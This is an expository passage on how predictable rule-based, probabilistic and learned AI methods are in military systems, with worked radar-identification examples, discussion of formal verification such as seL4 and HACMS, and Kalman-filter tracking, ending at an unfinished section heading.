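# Rule-based, probabilistic and learned AI in military systems, and how predictable each is

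## What predictability means, and the three families of methods

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement. It sorts aircraft on radar screens, picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets, plans supplies, flies aircraft and drafts staff papers. Some of it runs inside weapons, but much more is part of decision-support systems, which give people information, rankings or recommendations and leave the decision to them.

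Engineers build military AI systems from three families of methods. A rule-based method applies rules or logical statements that people wrote. This family includes planning by search over such statements. A probabilistic method represents uncertainty with an explicit probability model and updates it as measurements arrive. A learned model, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters that a training procedure fitted to data, which is why many authors call it "data-driven".

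A commander who switches on a military AI system, or acts on its advice, needs some idea beforehand of what it will do. "Predictable" covers several properties, and a system can have one and lack another. The common view that rules are predictable and learned models are not is therefore only partly true.

### One radar track, three labels

Suppose an air-defence radar detects an object moving at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound at sea level, and descending. The radar builds a record of the object from successive echoes, called a track. The crew sends an identification query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and gets no reply.

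A rule-based program might contain one line: if a track is faster than 250 metres a second, is descending and has not answered, label it hostile. This track meets all three conditions and gets the label. A probabilistic program starts from an estimate of how common hostile aircraft are in that airspace, adjusts it for how often hostile and friendly aircraft show each of these features, and returns a figure such as 80% hostile. A learned classifier puts the same measurements through a formula whose parameters come from training on earlier tracks of known identity, and returns a score for each class; nobody wrote down a speed limit. (The 250 and the 80% are made up for illustration.)

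If the aircraft is a friendly fighter returning home with a broken transponder (the device that answers the query), the rule gets it wrong. Anyone who had read the rule and knew about the broken transponder could have predicted the mistake, but an operator at the screen who knew neither would be surprised.

### Predictability and reliability

People in this field use "predictable" and related terms loosely. *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study of the subject by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted "significant ambiguity" over what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability, reliability, explainability and understandability as dimensions of a single concept, but they are worth distinguishing.

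Predictability is how well one can foresee what a system will do in a given situation. Reliability is how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, makes much the same distinction. It treats reliability as a measure of how often a system fails and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

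*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) describes six imaginary self-driving cars that are equally reliable but not equally predictable. Each has an average performance of 62.5% over a range of roads and weather. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on fog, and those of cars C and D on both. No simple formula based on those two features captures how cars E and F fail, and their failures may have no pattern at all. The owner of car A can therefore get much better performance by keeping it off mountain roads, while the owner of car F has no such rule to follow.

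The other example is a program that sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments. If it picks at random, it is right 20% of the time. We can be confident of that figure before the program handles any complaints, but nobody can predict which complaints it will send to the wrong department. A program that always picks a wrong department is useless, even though it is perfectly predictable.

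Zhou and colleagues measure this using a chosen set of predictors, which can be people, formulas or other programs. Each predictor assigns a probability to the system's success at each task and receives a penalty based on the distance between its probabilities and the outcomes. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor achieves. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. For the random router, the best possible forecast is 0.2 every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. For the always-wrong router, the best forecast is 0, and the penalty is also 0. A program that succeeds or fails on a coin toss scores 0.25, the highest penalty possible under the best forecast.

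The forecast of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency. When a system is calibrated, 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right. Good calibration alone therefore does not help anyone tell the router's correct answers from its wrong ones.

The definition refers to a set of predictors, so a system's predictability depends on who is predicting it. Car C is hard to predict for someone who knows only the road, but fairly easy for someone who also knows the weather. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, takes a similar view of military systems. It describes predictability as neither static nor universally measurable, and as varying with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the system's surroundings.

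### Why a deterministic system can still surprise

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Several authors use this property to distinguish older tools from newer ones. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes rule-based algorithms as consistently yielding the same output for a given input. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned, the ICRC contrasts deterministic, rule-based decision support with machine-learning tools that work on a "stochastic (probability) basis".

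The families differ, but determinism is a poor way to distinguish them. A neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training will normally give the same image the same score every time. Probability enters through the meaning of the score and through the training data, which are a sample of the world. The network is hard to predict because nobody can tell by inspecting its millions of parameters what score a new image will get. The word "stochastic" fits language models better, because they usually draw each next word at random from a computed distribution. This produces run-to-run variation, in which the same system gives different outputs when it repeats the same task.

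Rules can surprise people even when nothing about them is random. The crew in the example lacked some of the facts that led to the rule's mistake. In larger systems, the surprise often comes from interactions between parts. Spazian and colleagues describe hidden interactions, within one system or between several, that create unintended feedback loops, though they add that such effects may be more likely where machine learning is present. Maintenance can also cause surprises. According to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, each corrected software error and each added feature can change a complex system's behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal. An operator who learned last year's version may therefore be wrong about how this year's will behave, even if both versions consist entirely of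 rules.

### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, distinguishes two kinds of predictability that people tend to confuse. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs in use as it did in testing, while operational predictability concerns how well people can anticipate its individual actions.

The complaint router has the first but not the second. The reverse is also possible, and may be more instructive for armed forces. Suppose testers tried the three-condition rule on a range where one friendly aircraft in a hundred had a dead transponder, and the army then uses the system in a campaign where friendly pilots switch theirs off to avoid detection. Someone who sees the track data can still predict every label, but the error rate in the test report no longer applies. This is called distribution shift, a difference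 between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. The term comes from machine learning, but distribution shift can just as easily invalidate the test score of a hand-written rule.

UNIDIR (2021), in a guide to its publications, concludes that we cannot always expect an autonomous system to perform as well in the field as it did in development or testing. It calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because we can be sure that some will occur but cannot say which. A known failure rate helps a ministry decide how many systems to buy, but it is much less useful to an officer assessing a single track on the screen.

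### Predicting the process, the action or the result

The ICRC's 2019 paper distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from broad predictability, which is knowing the outcome. Every autonomous system is unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it and its user does not control those surroundings. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which specific target it will strike, or when and where. According to the ICRC, machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

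In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) use the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of answering, at the time of deployment, the question "what will an AI system do?" The problem covers correct outcomes as well as errors. They argue that even a system free of design faults may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that were unforeseeable when it was deployed. The friendly fighter is an example of a formally correct but unwanted output, because the hostile label follows correctly from the rule. Taddeo and colleagues also want governance to focus on the team of people and machine, since the outcome depends on both.

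Zhou and colleagues aim only to predict whether a system will succeed, rather than each action it takes. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to know whether it will arrive safely. This is usually easier to predict than each turn of the steering wheel, and it does not require understanding how the car makes its decisions. People can judge the car's chances by the road and the weather, and another program can learn from the system's past successes and failures to predict when it is likely to succeed.

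For a delivery robot, this seems a good answer to the ICRC, whose paper calls the functioning of deep neural networks "neither predictable nor explainable", but it is a weaker answer in war. The second program is also a learned model, and it works only while new cases resemble the recorded ones. The ICRC's later observations stress that adversaries deliberately behave in deceptive ways, which quickly makes training data obsolete. When there is no record for the conditions at hand, people have only their knowledge of the process to go on. Someone who can read the three-condition rule, for example, can work out how it will label an aircraft type that first flew last week.

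Restricting how a system is used can also make it more predictable, even if nobody understands it any better. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, the environment, the duration and the area of operation. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the conditions in which tests have shown a system to work and in which its owner allows its use. Zhou and colleagues formalise a similar idea with two thresholds. Within the permitted region, expected performance must exceed the first threshold and the predictor's error must stay below the second. The second threshold matters because a region can look safe on average even when nobody can tell its good cases from its bad ones.

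### Understandability, verification and validation

Understandability is how far a person can grasp why a system does what it does. It often accompanies predictability, but either can occur alone. A person can fully understand the random router and still be unable to predict where it will send the next complaint. An analyst who has worked with an image recogniser for a year may know very well that it fails at dusk without knowing why.

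Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether the system and the specification suit the real task. The three-condition rule passes verification easily because testers can confirm that it labels as hostile every track that meets the conditions and no others. The friendly fighter is a validation problem because the specification left out something that happens in real airspace.

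Verification is difficult for learned models. No engineer can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like in every photograph, and Zhou and colleagues find that general-purpose models have no specification at all to verify against. Validation is hard for all three families. Spazian and colleagues conclude that testing may not be able to cover all the problems a complex autonomous system might encounter in a complex environment.

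### Where armed forces use each family

Decision-support tools date from the 1970s and at first relied on elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems called military AI. Machine learning has since moved much of the work from writing rules to training on data, though unevenly.

| Military function | Families usually found | Examples and remarks |
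|---|---|---|
| Air-defence classification | Rule-based, sometimes with probabilistic scores; learned classifiers are a newer addition | Decision support that detects and sorts objects in the sky is decades old |
| Tracking | Probabilistic | Filters that estimate position and speed from noisy radar echoes |
| Logistics planning | Rule-based search and optimisation; learned models for forecasts | Maintenance schedules that draw on sensor data and repair logs |
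| Image recognition | Learned | The US Project Maven, for drone video; South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, with training on over 800,000 frames |
| Target scoring | Learned, or a formula with weights that people chose | Israel's Lavender and the US Skynet programme, which scored individuals partly from phone data |
| Flight control | Rule-based control laws with probabilistic estimates of the aircraft's state; learned controllers in trials | Helsing's Centaur, which flew a Gripen-E fighter in a test with a human supervisor aboard |
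| Staff work with language models | Learned, often with written rules as filters | Summaries, briefings and draft reports |

Few products use methods from only one family. Even the air-defence example combines two in practice, because the figure of 300 metres a second comes from a probabilistic filter, and any error in it passes straight into the rule. Wood and colleagues describe a larger example, MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir. Its learned models detect objects in images and extract information from text, user-defined rules trigger alerts, and a language interface takes questions in plain English.

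Makers and armed forces rarely disclose how a system combines these methods. Wood and colleagues acknowledge making educated guesses about the more secret systems, and they can report little about Titan, a Palantir targeting truck for the US Army, except that it uses AI for targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution against definitive statements about the exact technologies in the systems they review. Israel has likened Gospel, its tool for finding buildings and other structures to attack, to a glorified Excel sheet, while press accounts describe it as processing drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how much of Gospel is rule-based and how much is learned, so they cannot infer from them how predictable it is.

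### Whether rule-based automation counts as AI

Authors also disagree about what counts as AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues reserve the term for techniques that "extract statistical patterns from large datasets" and exclude the automated tools that militaries have used for decades. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, under which an AI system can learn from data and improve its own behaviour. They reject the broader definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which describes the field as building agents that do the right thing, given an objective that people supply. They object that this definition would include a toaster.

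The toaster objection is fair, but the narrow definition has problems too. If only learned models count as AI, the claim that military AI is less predictable than older automation becomes almost true by definition, and the failures of rule-based air-defence systems are excluded from the evidence. On a strict reading, Floridi's wording might even exclude an image recogniser whose maker froze its parameters before delivery, since it no longer improves its own behaviour.

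Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention need not contain AI (some writers count landmines as such weapons), and that the UN expert group on these weapons has mostly stayed neutral about the technology inside them.

Wood and colleagues prefer to name the specific system instead of calling it "AI", because objections to one system often do not apply to another. Ethnic bias is an obvious worry with a face-recognition tool. With a program that transcribes and translates intercepted speech, the more likely problem is a local dialect that its training data did not cover. Their advice is sensible both within each family and between them. However, comparing the three families requires a definition of AI broad enough to include rule-based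 and probabilistic systems as well as learned models.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how these systems behave comes from six kinds of source, each with limits. Mathematical analysis can prove that a property holds in every case covered by its assumptions, but not that a battlefield meets those assumptions. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and measure the effect, though usually on public models and data rather than fielded products. Studies of operators show when people check a machine's output and when they accept it unchecked, mostly in simulated tasks where mistakes cannot kill anyone. Official tests try the real product under stated conditions, but live trials are few because they are expensive, and ministries publish only part of the results. Combat records come from the conditions that matter most, but the ground truth (the independently established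 facts used to judge whether an output was right) is often missing or held by a party with an interest in the answer. Accident inquiries reconstruct single failures in more detail than any other source, but they cannot show how often failures occur because they start from failures.

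## Rule-based and planning systems: what can be proved from the design

Mathematical analysis can prove the most about programs whose logic was written by people. An analyst can draw conclusions from the code about how such a program behaves on every possible input, including untested ones. How much the analyst can prove depends on how the program computes its output from its inputs.

### From rules to a label

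The three-condition rule for the radar track fits on one line. Larger systems keep their rules in a list, the rule base, and apply them with a general program called an inference engine. Suppose an air-defence rule base contains these five rules (invented, like the earlier figures):

1. If a track has not answered the identification query, mark it unidentified.
2. If a track is faster than 250 metres a second and descending, mark it as flying an attack profile.
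3. If a track is unidentified and flying an attack profile, label it hostile.
4. If a track is hostile and less than 40 kilometres away, recommend engagement.
5. If a track is inside the corridor for returning aircraft, label it friendly.

The engine starts with the facts from the radar: 300 metres a second, descending, no reply, 30 kilometres away. It compares them with the conditions of every rule. Rules 1 and 2 match, so it adds their conclusions to the facts. Rule 3 now matches, and the engine classifies the track as hostile. Rule 4 then matches, and the engine recommends engagement. It stops when no rule adds anything new. Engineers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether the track is hostile, and looks for rules and facts that would answer it.

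Anyone can work out from the first three rules which harmless aircraft they will label hostile. These include the friendly fighter with the broken transponder, a fighter whose crew loaded yesterday's codes, and a friendly cruise missile in its final dive, which carries no transponder. An airliner can also be labelled hostile. It cruises at about 240 metres a second through the air, but radar measures speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 30 metres a second raises the measured speed to 270. If the airliner then starts its descent, and the query is an encrypted military one that civilian transponders cannot answer, it meets every condition. The rules also miss some real threats, such as a missile skimming the sea in level flight or an attack drone flying at 50 metres a second.

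Rule 5 is harder to reason about because it can conflict with rule 3. If the friendly fighter is inside the return corridor, rule 3 labels it hostile and rule 5 labels it friendly, so the engine needs a policy for conflicts. If the earlier rule in the list prevails, the fighter is labelled hostile. If rule 5 has priority, the fighter is labelled friendly, but so is any enemy aircraft whose pilot has found out where the corridor is and flies in it. None of the five rules specifies which policy applies. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, describes the specification of such a system as implicit. People supply facts and rules and the engine recombines them, but no document sets out what the whole system will do.

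### State machines and planners

A state machine adds memory. Its designers list the states a thing can be in, the events that can happen to it, and the state that follows each event. A track might be new, queried, friendly, hostile or engaged. Sending the signal turns a new track into a queried one. A reply then makes it friendly, ten seconds of silence make it hostile, and an operator's order makes a hostile track engaged. The same event can therefore have different effects depending on the track's current state. If the designers didn't specify what a reply does to an engaged track, a late reply changes nothing and the missile continues toward its target.

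Planners search for a combination of actions or assignments that satisfies written requirements. For example, suppose three ships each need a port's only berth for one day, and the berth is available for three days. The engineers must arrive before the ammunition, because they have to build the store for it, and the hospital ship must arrive by day 2. A constraint-based planner tries one assignment and checks which others it rules out. If the engineers take day 1, the hospital ship must take day 2, which leaves day 3 for the ammunition. If the planner reached a dead end, it would go back and try another day for the engineers. A search-based planner similarly explores sequences of actions. It starts from the present situation, considers each action whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting situation, and continues until it reaches the goal.

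If such a program is correct, every plan it returns will satisfy the written constraints. If the berth closes on day 3, a complete search also proves that no plan exists. It is harder to predict which valid plan the program will return. A planner that places the hospital ship first would put it on day 1, the engineers on day 2 and the ammunition on day 3. That plan is as good as the earlier one, but it moves two of the three ships to different days. On large problems, a small change in the data can rearrange much of a schedule, and a planner that stops at a time limit may give different answers on a faster computer.

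### Aegis, DART and TacAir-Soar

Aegis, which defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers against aircraft and missiles, takes many of its rules from the ship's crew. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a naval officer at the Naval War College, describes how operators type if-then "doctrine statements" into a console. The statements test a tracked object's position, course, speed and identity, its response to the friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes statements to suit them. The crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region. Verifying the software at the factory therefore does not verify these rules, because the crew has not yet written them.

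When a track looks like an incoming missile, Aegis computes a firing solution and can choose and launch a weapon without human action. NAVSEA, the navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, treats rapid reaction and automation that reduces dependence on operators as central to the design. In practice, according to Montgomery, the navy interrupts the sequence before engagement, both in the doctrine statements and with a keyed device called the Fire Inhibit Switch, which can disable the missile launchers. While the switch disables the launchers, no combination of doctrine statements can fire a missile, and an officer can rely on that without having read the statements.

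The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) planned transport for US forces during the Gulf crisis of 1991. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, accounting for starting points, destinations, routes and the capacity of ports and airfields. It produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. The textbook also reports a statement by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. DARPA had paid for the work, so its assessment is hardly neutral. A plan produced quickly can also still be based on a wrong figure for a port's capacity.

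TacAir-Soar is a program of more than 5,000 rules that flies simulated aircraft in training exercises. In each cycle, rules whose conditions match the current situation propose actions, other rules rank the proposals, and the program selects one. It breaks a large goal, such as intercepting an enemy, into smaller ones, such as getting within range and launching a missile. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, report that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997 and could accept new orders in flight. This shows that written rules can sustain varied behaviour for two days, but the sensor data came from a simulator, so the exercise could not show how the rules would handle data from a real radar.

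### Checking every state

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case, while testing covers only the cases someone thought to run. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) arranges the available methods on a scale from testing to theorem proving. Methods closer to theorem proving give stronger conclusions but generally require more expertise.

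Model checking comes just below theorem proving. Engineers give the checker a model of the system and a property that should always hold, and it explores every state the model can reach. For the state machine above, the property might be that a reply always cancels an engagement. The checker follows a track from new to queried, hostile and engaged, then applies a reply and finds the track still engaged. It returns this sequence as a counterexample, which shows the engineers where a line is missing.

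Checking every case becomes impractical as conditions are added, because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, so *n* conditions give 2 to the power *n*. The three conditions of the original rule give eight cases, only one of which produces the label "hostile". Forty conditions give about 1.1 trillion cases, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in 13 days. With sixty conditions, the same computer would need about 36,500 years. A radar following 100 tracks, with three conditions for each, has 300 conditions and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

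Engineers reduce the number by simplifying the model. If the label on one track never depends on another track, they need to check only the eight cases for a single track. This fails when tracks compete for something, such as the last two missiles in the launcher, because the recommendation for one track then depends on all the others. Menzies and Pecheur warn that simplification can remove details that matter to the property, so engineers often have to rework the model several times. They add that a planner or diagnostic program that works from a written model of its domain has an advantage, because that model is already fairly abstract and a checker can use it with little adaptation.

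NASA's Remote Agent, which combined a planner, a program that carried out the plans and a diagnostic component, is an example of what testing can miss. It controlled the Deep Space One probe in 1999. Despite a year of extensive testing, it froze soon after taking control because two parts of the software were each waiting for the other. The deadlock required unlikely timing that had never occurred in the tests. Before the flight, NASA researchers had used a model checker on a different part of the same program and found very similar errors there.

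### Proving a property from the code

Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps instead of visiting states one by one. One property to prove is that the five-rule system never labels a track hostile once the track has answered the query. Only rule 3 assigns that label, and it requires the mark "unidentified", which only rule 1 assigns, and only to tracks that have not answered. The property therefore seems to hold for every speed and height and any number of tracks.

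But the argument has a gap. A track may receive the mark and reply a moment later, so the proof also needs the engine to delete the mark, and any label based on it, when a reply arrives. Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof, would not accept the argument until someone supplied that step. Finding such gaps is much of the practical value of attempting a proof. If a colleague later adds a sixth rule that labels every track from a certain direction hostile, the proof fails at the new rule.

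DARPA tried methods of this kind on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the main components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and which can exchange messages. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that the designers of seL4 proved that its code does what its specification requires. This proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers often exploit. The designers also proved that the kernel prevents programs from reading or altering data without permission.

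The programme hired attackers to test the results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they first took over an ordinary quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. They could not break into the version with formally verified software. Boeing engineers, most of them without a background in formal methods, then rebuilt software on the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, so that seL4 kept its programs apart. During a flight in Arizona in February 2017, hostile code attacked the mission computer from the camera software and from an infected USB stick. It compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

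The evidence does not support the magazine's claim that the quadcopter's new software is unhackable. The tests show only that particular attackers failed in the time they had. The proofs are stronger evidence, but much of the vehicles' software had none. The kernel proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its makers describe and that the start-up code is correct, and it does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. An enemy can also jam the radio or transmit false satellite-navigation signals without breaking into the kernel.

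DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, concludes that software built this way can withstand cyber threats and operate effectively in military applications. This is a fair claim about security, but the proofs do not show that the helicopter will choose a sensible route or recognise what its camera sees, because the kernel's specification does not include those requirements.

### What the specification leaves out

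CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a case in which a mismatch between a system's specification and the real world might have started a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. According to the report, an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". If the designers had specified that such a flash counted as a launch, even a flawless proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

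Kroll and Berzins think that rules can even hide this gap. Their category of "model-driven" systems, in which the designers' choices about rules and structure matter more than their choices about data, includes expert systems (rule bases that encode specialists' knowledge). They find such systems easier to verify than learned ones because the parts are explicit and there is something to check them against. But because the rules look free-standing, people forget that they rest on assumptions about the world, which can go out of date. The figure of 250 metres a second, for example, is somebody's judgement about the aircraft flying when they wrote the rule, though it looks like a fact about hostile aircraft.

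Noisy sensors cause a different problem. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 247 metres a second and the radar's speed estimates are centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 5. About 27% of the estimates will exceed 250, so the speed condition will switch on and off even though the aircraft is doing nothing unusual. The rule's output is then partly random, although the rule itself is deterministic. Kroll and Berzins advise treating every model that takes real-world inputs as partly random, even if all its rules are deterministic. Anyone who claims that the effect is small enough to ignore should have to show that it is.

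Rules also interact, and five thousand of them form about 12.5 million pairs, too many for any author to consider each one. Montgomery reports that Aegis operators lack confidence in the system's more autonomous mode, partly because they do not understand how doctrine statements interact and partly because radar can miss real objects or show false ones. The paper cites only one interview for this, with a former air-defence instructor, so it does not establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that even people who write the rules can have trouble foreseeing their combined effect.

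An enemy can also exploit a system's predictable behaviour, which CNAS calls "behavioral hacking". A hostile pilot who has learned the threshold can fly at 240 metres a second and never meet the condition. Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, but an opponent may be able to infer them by sending aircraft past the radar at different speeds and watching how the defenders respond.

### Whether faults can be traced and corrected

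Defenders of rule-based systems can reply that the systems' faults are at least traceable, because an engine can record which rules it applied and in what order. If it labels an airliner hostile, investigators can follow the record back to the speed threshold, change it and run the model checker again. Remote Agent supports this view, since engineers identified the cause of the deadlock and restarted the software two days later, after which it completed all its objectives. CNAS also notes that the US Army has corrected the faults in its Patriot air-defence system and operator training that led to fatal attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003.

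The reply is a good one when a single owner controls the whole program and has a full record of what it did, but it is weaker when several owners' systems interact. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. The official investigation attributed the start of the fall to one automated sale, completed in 20 minutes when it would normally have taken hours, and to its interaction with high-speed trading programs. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation, and a senior regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for conditions that led to the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to a combination of causes. Opposing armies are even less likely than rival traders to show each other their code, and CNAS observes that in war nobody can halt the interaction between opposing systems as a stock market's circuit breakers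 halt trading.

Kroll and Berzins add that model-driven systems can be harder to correct than data-driven ones, because engineers have to modify the system itself to close the gap between it and the world. Even after finding the line that produced a bad label, they still have to decide what should replace it. Raising the threshold from 250 to 280 metres a second would spare the airliner with the tailwind but also let through a missile diving at 270.

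## Probabilistic estimation: what the mathematics guarantees and assumes

The speed rule reduces an uncertain measurement to a yes or a no, whereas a probabilistic method assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as evidence arrives. Mathematicians have proved strong results about how well such methods perform, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the target, the sensor and the enemy.

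### Bayes's rule and base rates

Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a probability. For a track that has not answered the identification query, it is:

P(hostile | silent) = P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(silent)

The vertical bar means "given". P(hostile) is the prior, the probability before the evidence. It usually comes from the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile.

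Suppose one track in 100 is hostile, and a reply is missing with probability 0.95 if the aircraft is hostile and 0.05 if friendly. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, of which 95 are silent, and 9,900 are friendly, of which 495 are silent. The chance that a silent track is hostile is therefore 95 out of 590, or about 16%. It is this low because friendly aircraft outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, while silence is only 19 times as likely from a hostile aircraft.

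Now the track descends, which hostile aircraft do with probability 0.8 and friendly ones with probability 0.1. If the two cues are independent for each kind of aircraft, silent aircraft descend as often as others of their kind. On average, 76 of the 95 silent hostile tracks and 49.5 of the 495 silent friendly ones descend, so the chance that this track is hostile rises to about 61%.

But suppose friendly aircraft fall silent because of battle damage, and the same damage forces 80% of them down. Then 396 of the 495 silent friendly tracks are descending, and the chance that a silent, descending track is hostile is still 76 out of 472, or 16%. Friendly aircraft overall can still descend 10% of the time, so an analyst who measured each cue separately would miss the dependence. NATO's standard for combining such evidence, *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer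 edition, has a chapter on dependencies.

The prior matters just as much. With independent cues, the 61% falls to 13% if one track in 1,000 is hostile and rises to 94% if one in ten is. Air-traffic records can supply a base rate for peacetime, but any rate used on the first night of a war is a guess.

### The Kalman filter

The speeds and positions in these examples come from a tracking filter, most often some version of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It maintains an estimate x of the target's state, such as its distance and speed, and a matrix P that describes the uncertainty of the estimate. In each cycle it first predicts where the target will be:

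x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F is the motion model, Fᵀ is its transpose, and Q adds uncertainty for gusts and turns that the model leaves out. When the radar delivers a measurement z, the filter updates the prediction:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

H selects the quantities that the radar measures, R is the variance of the radar's noise, and I is the identity matrix. The difference between measurement and prediction, z − H x⁻, is called the innovation, and the gain K determines how much of it the filter adds to the estimate.

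Suppose the track is 30,000 metres away with a standard deviation of 40 metres, and is closing at 300 metres a second with a standard deviation of 30. One second later, the predicted distance is 29,700 metres. If the two errors are unrelated and Q is zero for this step, the variance of the prediction is 40² + 30² = 2,500, which is a standard deviation of 50 metres. A radar with a standard deviation of 100 metres measures 29,600. The gain for distance is 2,500 / (2,500 + 10,000) = 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 29,680 metres. The new standard deviation is about 45 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar alone.

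This radar measured only distance, but an object that is closer than predicted is probably also faster than estimated. The filter therefore raises its estimate of the closing speed to about 307 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 29. The speed rule would use only the estimate of 307. With the standard deviation, the estimate implies a 98% chance that the true speed is above 250, and an operator could treat that differently from a 55% chance.

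No other method has a smaller mean squared error, and the stated uncertainty is correct, provided that the target moves as F and Q describe and that the noise is bell-shaped, has variance R and is independent from one measurement to the next. An engineer can also calculate how accurate the filter will be before it has tracked anything, because z does not appear in the formulas for K and P. Few other military programs are as technically predictable. However, P stays just as small when the measurements contradict the predictions.

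Radars measure distances and angles, which are not linear functions of position, so most fielded trackers use approximations of the filter that the optimality proof does not cover. The equations also assume an accurate clock, and this assumption failed in a Patriot battery in 1991.

### Targets that manoeuvre

After a long straight flight, the gain may have settled at 0.05. If the target then turns, the filter corrects only a twentieth of the gap between prediction and measurement in each cycle, and the estimate can fall further behind, which engineers call divergence. A larger Q makes the filter respond faster but its estimates noisier in straight flight.

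A common remedy is the interacting multiple-model filter. It runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with a different assumption about the target's motion, and blends their estimates, giving more weight to the filters that best predicted the latest measurement. It needs a fixed table of probabilities that the target will switch from one kind of motion to another. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro, 2026) reports that many interceptors use this filter. The paper simulates an interceptor that has to strike a fast, evading target directly, and counts a pass within 25 centimetres as a hit. Each figure below comes from 5,000 runs.

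| Conditions | Hits with a single filter | Hits with a multiple-model filter |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no evasion | 100% | 100% |
| Noise only | 81% | 71% |
| Evasion only | 53% | 69% |
| Noise and evasion | 40% | 47% |

When the interceptor received the target's true velocity instead of the filter's estimate, it hit 91% of the time despite the noise and the evasion. Most of the misses therefore came from estimation errors. The hit rate also depended heavily on how the target manoeuvred. With the single filter, it was 83% against a target that changed its acceleration abruptly once, but only 23% against one that weaved at a varying frequency. The software was the same in both tests, but a buyer who knew only the first figure would badly overestimate the weapon.

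These results come from simulations that Gaudet and colleagues ran to promote their own filter, which has a learned component and scored 62% with noise and evasion. Someone with more interest in the two standard filters might have tuned them better.

### Assigning detections to targets

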